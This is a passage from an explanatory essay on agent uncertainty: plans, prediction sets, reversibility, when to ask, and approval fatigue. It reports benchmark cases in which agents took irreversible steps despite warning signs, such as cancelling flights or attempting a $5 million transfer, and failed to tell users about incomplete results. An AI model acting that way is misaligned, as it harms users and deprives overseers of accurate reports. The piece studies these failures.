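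The answer "dog" is true whenever "Labrador" is, but a vague plan is neither true nor false, and someone has to make it specific before it can be carried out. Leaving it vague helps only if new information arrives before then, from a search, a person or the results of earlier steps.

A coarse plan can also seem sensible when no detailed version of it would work. For example, "cancel the flight and book a later one" fails if the later flights are full. Coarse labels don't have this problem, because if a photograph shows a dog, some more specific label is correct.

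The root of a label hierarchy is always true, but doing nothing is not always safe for an agent. An agent that does nothing may miss a deadline, and one that stops halfway may leave things worse than it found them. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a chatbot's mistake changes nothing outside the conversation, while an agent's early mistake can limit later corrections. A coarser plan should therefore preserve the agent's options.

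### Outlines and gaps

Planning from coarse to fine is an old idea. Earl Sacerdoti's *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (1974) describes ABSTRIPS, a program that planned a robot's movements between rooms. It ranked the conditions for each action by how hard they were to bring about. Its first plan dealt only with the hardest conditions, such as being in the right room, and later passes added details such as standing next to the door. If a detail proved impossible, the program revised the coarser plan.

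Daniel Weld's *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* (1994) covers planners that also leave the order of steps open. Such a planner might record that a traveller must pack and buy a ticket before leaving, and order those two steps only if one would undo the other. A plan with four unordered steps represents 24 possible sequences, much as "dog" represents several breeds.

These planners postponed choices to save computation, and their designs assumed that the effects of each action were known. An agent that doesn't know these effects can instead use an outline to carry out the steps it is sure of, then use what it learns to choose the rest.

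In a program with holes, the gaps mark doubt. Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, start from the program a language model considers most likely. They break it into a syntax tree, in which each piece of code lies inside a larger piece, and replace doubtful pieces with holes. The result stands for every program that someone could produce by filling the holes. A hole must replace a complete unit, so "print([1,2,3])" can become "print([??])" but not "print([??)". The method has two stages:

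1. For each of a series of thresholds, an integer program removes as little code as possible while making the rest probable enough. Each more cautious version keeps all the gaps of the one before.
2. A calibration set identifies the most specific version that meets the user's error limit, with a PAC guarantee.

With a limit of 15%, the method removed about 45% of the syntax tree from database queries and about 55% from Python programs. A simpler rule that removed the least likely pieces one at a time removed about ten percentage points more. Without holes, the models' programs matched the reference about 70% and 74% of the time, respectively, so the extra reliability required removing roughly half of the code. Part of this loss comes from the strict test, which counts a program as wrong if it differs from the reference, even if it works equally well. The models are also long out of date.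 Allowing more than one hole made little difference, which suggests that most errors are in one part of a program.

A program with holes cannot run, so it is more useful to a programmer, who can fill the holes, than to an agent working alone. Khakhar and colleagues did not test such programs with programmers.

The facts an agent passes from one step to the next are different, because they are true or false like any other claim. Huang and colleagues designed their method, which keeps, coarsens or omits each claim, with agents in mind. In their example, the evidence confirms that the parties signed an agreement in Geneva, but not the year given in the draft. If the agent leaves out the year, a later step that needs it has to look it up instead of relying on one that may be false. Huang and colleagues suggest that later components could also use these edits to decide when to search again or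 call a person. They tested the method on finished answers, so they did not measure whether it improves later steps.

### Asking when more than one step remains

Ren and colleagues' system, KnowNo, uses a prediction set to decide when a robot should ask for help:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses a letter, and the system reads off the probability of each one.
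3. The system keeps every option above a conformal threshold, which comes from 400 labelled scenarios.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose among them, and the person stops the robot if none is right.

This turns a guarantee about prediction sets into one about plans, provided that a person always chooses the right option when they see it. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to someone's preferences, only some of which it knew. Each of the two methods that asked for help had 50 runs.

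| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Uncalibrated sets | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| KnowNo, with a 75% target | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate, but the robot interrupted someone in almost every run. Many of these interruptions were unavoidable, since no model can infer a preference that nobody has stated.

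In a kitchen test with an 85% target, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of scenarios and completed 76% of the tasks, compared with 51% without help. Its plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot failed to carry out some of them, which the guarantee does not cover. Ren and colleagues repeated the planning part with GPT-3.5, a worse model that was biased towards options D and E. KnowNo kept the share of right plans at 87% by asking for help more often, in 86% of scenarios.

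### Errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To complete all 20 without a mistake 95% of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.7% of the time.

A guarantee for each step is not enough to predict how often whole runs succeed, because real errors are seldom independent. If the errors all fall in the same few difficult runs, 95% reliability per step can mean that 95% of runs are free of errors. The same reliability can also mean that every run contains exactly one error and none succeeds.

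One remedy is the Bonferroni correction. With a 5% limit over 20 steps, it allows each step to fail 0.25% of the time. The correction works no matter how the errors are related. But a conformal threshold that strict needs at least 399 calibration examples and often leaves many options in the set.

KnowNo treats a whole run as one calibration example. The run's score is the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step. If the right options had probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, the score is 0.3, because only a threshold of 0.3 or lower would have kept the right option in every set. The score at the usual conformal rank becomes the single threshold used at every step of a new run. The runs must be exchangeable, but the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way. Whole runs need more labelling than single steps. Preparing 400 runs took about four hours,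 compared with an hour and a half for 400 single steps.

Questions accumulate over a run just as errors do. In the sorting task, KnowNo asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of runs, which is about the rate expected for runs of three independent steps. If steps are independent, an agent that asks at only 5% of them would still interrupt 64% of 20-step runs.

The number of questions an agent asks doesn't show how reliable it is, because an agent that rarely asks may be accurate or overconfident. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) distinguishes how often an agent calls for help from how often its sets of options omit the right one. Only the first rate can be measured without knowing the right answers.

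### Steps that can be undone

Errors do less damage if an agent can notice and undo them. Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong steps in time, and the second attempt always succeeds. The failure rate per step then falls from 5% to 1%, and 82% of 20-step runs succeed instead of 36%.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes by what happens when new information shows they were wrong.

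| Class of action | Example | What a mistake leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading a file | Nothing to undo |
| Has an exact inverse | Moving a file to the trash | Nothing, once the agent restores it |
| Has a remedy but no exact inverse | Booking a room with a cancellation fee | The cost of the remedy |
| Has no remedy | Sending a confidential document | The full effect |

No planning method can remove the problems in the last two rows, because the actions themselves cause them. *Revisable by Design* therefore recommends adding ways to undo or compensate for actions to the agent's tools, and leaving irreversible steps until late. Delaying those steps is probably the closest an agent can come to giving a coarser answer. For example, an agent that drafts an email without sending it has done most of the work, and the user can still change anything in the draft.

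Engineers of safety-critical machines plan such retreats in advance. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs the machine while a simple, well-verified one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Standards for automated driving similarly define a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that the car should reach when it cannot or should not continue the trip. Where the car stops matters, because stopping in a fast lane creates a new danger.

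In Simplex, the switch depends on whether the fallback would still work, so it can happen even when the complex controller seems to be doing well. An agent could apply the same test by checking before each step whether it could still stop safely afterwards. For example, an agent changing a flight would reserve the new seat before cancelling the old one, because cancelling first would give up its fallback.

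### What agents do when they are unsure

Many agents fail this test. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other has a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record, that means the agent should refuse or ask a question instead. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but held back on only 59.1% of the others.

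The models were no more careful when the task would change something than when it required only a report. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. When the warning sign came up during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen it.

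Newer models are not always better at holding back. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that successive Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

Models do take reversibility into account when they judge an action that someone proposes. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the trash or deletes it permanently. Making an action irreversible lowered the share of cases in which a model chose to go ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. (Some of the pairs also changed something else, so reversibility may not explain all of this.)

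All ten models asked the user less often when they had to do the task themselves than when they judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a model's stated caution is evidently a poor predictor of its behaviour. Three of the models also received written rules about when to ask, and with those rules they made the right decision at least 97% of the time. A developer who knows which actions need approval should therefore specify them in written rules instead of leaving the decision to the model.

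Agents seldom chose a more limited version of the proposed action. Reviewers checked 200 of the tool calls and found only six that did something narrower or safer.

Being able to undo an action helps only if someone knows there is something to undo. A deleted item, for example, is lost permanently if nobody checks the trash before it empties. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents with tools that returned incomplete results, which could hide a second item matching the user's request. Some agents acted much more often when the action was reversible. But with one kind of incomplete result, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the problem in at most half of the cases where they acted.

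### Choosing the fallback

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adapts expected value to decisions that either the agent or a person could make. Under its rule, the agent should hand over a decision when its own expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the added loss from asking. High uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask, since the person may be just as unsure.

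Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of removing the wrong file, a user who checks has a 2% chance, and a question costs 2 minutes of the user's time. Recreating a deleted file takes 100 minutes, and restoring one from the trash takes 1 minute. The expected losses in minutes are:

| Action | Without asking | After asking |
|---|---|---|
| Delete permanently | 10 | 4 |
| Move to the trash | 0.1 | 2.02 |

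The agent should ask before deleting the file permanently, but moving it to the trash without asking is better still. Its confidence is the same in both rows, so a single confidence threshold could not produce this policy. If the user is away and the delay is as bad as losing 60 minutes, the loss from asking before a permanent deletion rises to 64 minutes, which is worse than deleting permanently without asking. The loss from moving the file to the trash is still 0.1 minutes.

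The rule depends on an accurate estimate of the agent's own error rate. If the agent believed that rate was 3%, it would expect a loss of 3 minutes from permanent deletion and would not ask, although the true expected loss is 10 minutes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves a bound on the extra loss from such miscalibration, and concludes that improving calibration helps more than improving the decision rule.

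An agent can also learn these comparisons from experience. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, distinguish four kinds of action: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. They copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, tried each available kind of action from each point, and let the agent finish the task. They scored every outcome as

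success − λ × interaction cost − η × critical error,

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required permission, and λ and η are the weights of the two penalties. A small model trained on these scores then chose the kind of action for a larger agent. It raised the agent's overall score on the benchmark by up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their data also suggest that one cautious turn gives little protection. Critical errors occurred in 4.3% of the runs that began with a question and 3.7% of those that began with an irreversible change. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because an irreversible change was possible at only about a fifth of the decision points. But the ordinary agent took over again after the first turn and could still make the mistake that the question had postponed.

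Whether to ask or search depends on what is missing. The agent has to ask what the user wants, because a search cannot reveal it, but it can search for facts the user may not know. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has the agent rate its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in the action, and requires it to ask a question when that uncertainty is too high. Training can also help. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, including clear ones.

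### When to ask

A question helps most when the agent asks it before acting on a wrong assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from task instructions and supplied it at a fixed point in the run. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of short tool-using tasks.

| When the information arrives | Missing goal | Missing input data |
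|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal after 30% of the run gave only about a quarter of the benefit of learning it after 10%. An agent cannot leave a vague goal open for long, because its first few actions already favour one interpretation. Agents can partly make up for missing input data by exploring, so learning about the data kept some value until about halfway through the run. Learning about it after 90% of the run did more harm than good. The groups of tasks were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

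When the models decided for themselves when to ask questions, they asked too late. In a separate test on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Too many questions

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people answer carefully, but people who get many questions stop reading them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Anthropic replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

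An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default for most individual and team subscribers. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, an agent that asks about everything cannot rely on the answers.

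Asking only before irreversible actions would take far less of people's attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asked before each of these would interrupt someone about once in 125 actions. This figure is rough because Claude classified the actions from limited context. The share of irreversible actions will probably grow as agents move from programming into areas such as finance.

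People also seem to pay more attention to whole plans than to single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but 3% of its permission requests. An outline lets the user see what the agent has understood while mistakes are still easy to correct, which fits Gulati and colleagues' finding that early questions are the most valuable. The rejections do not prove that people spot dangers in plans, though, since many users may have preferred a different approach.
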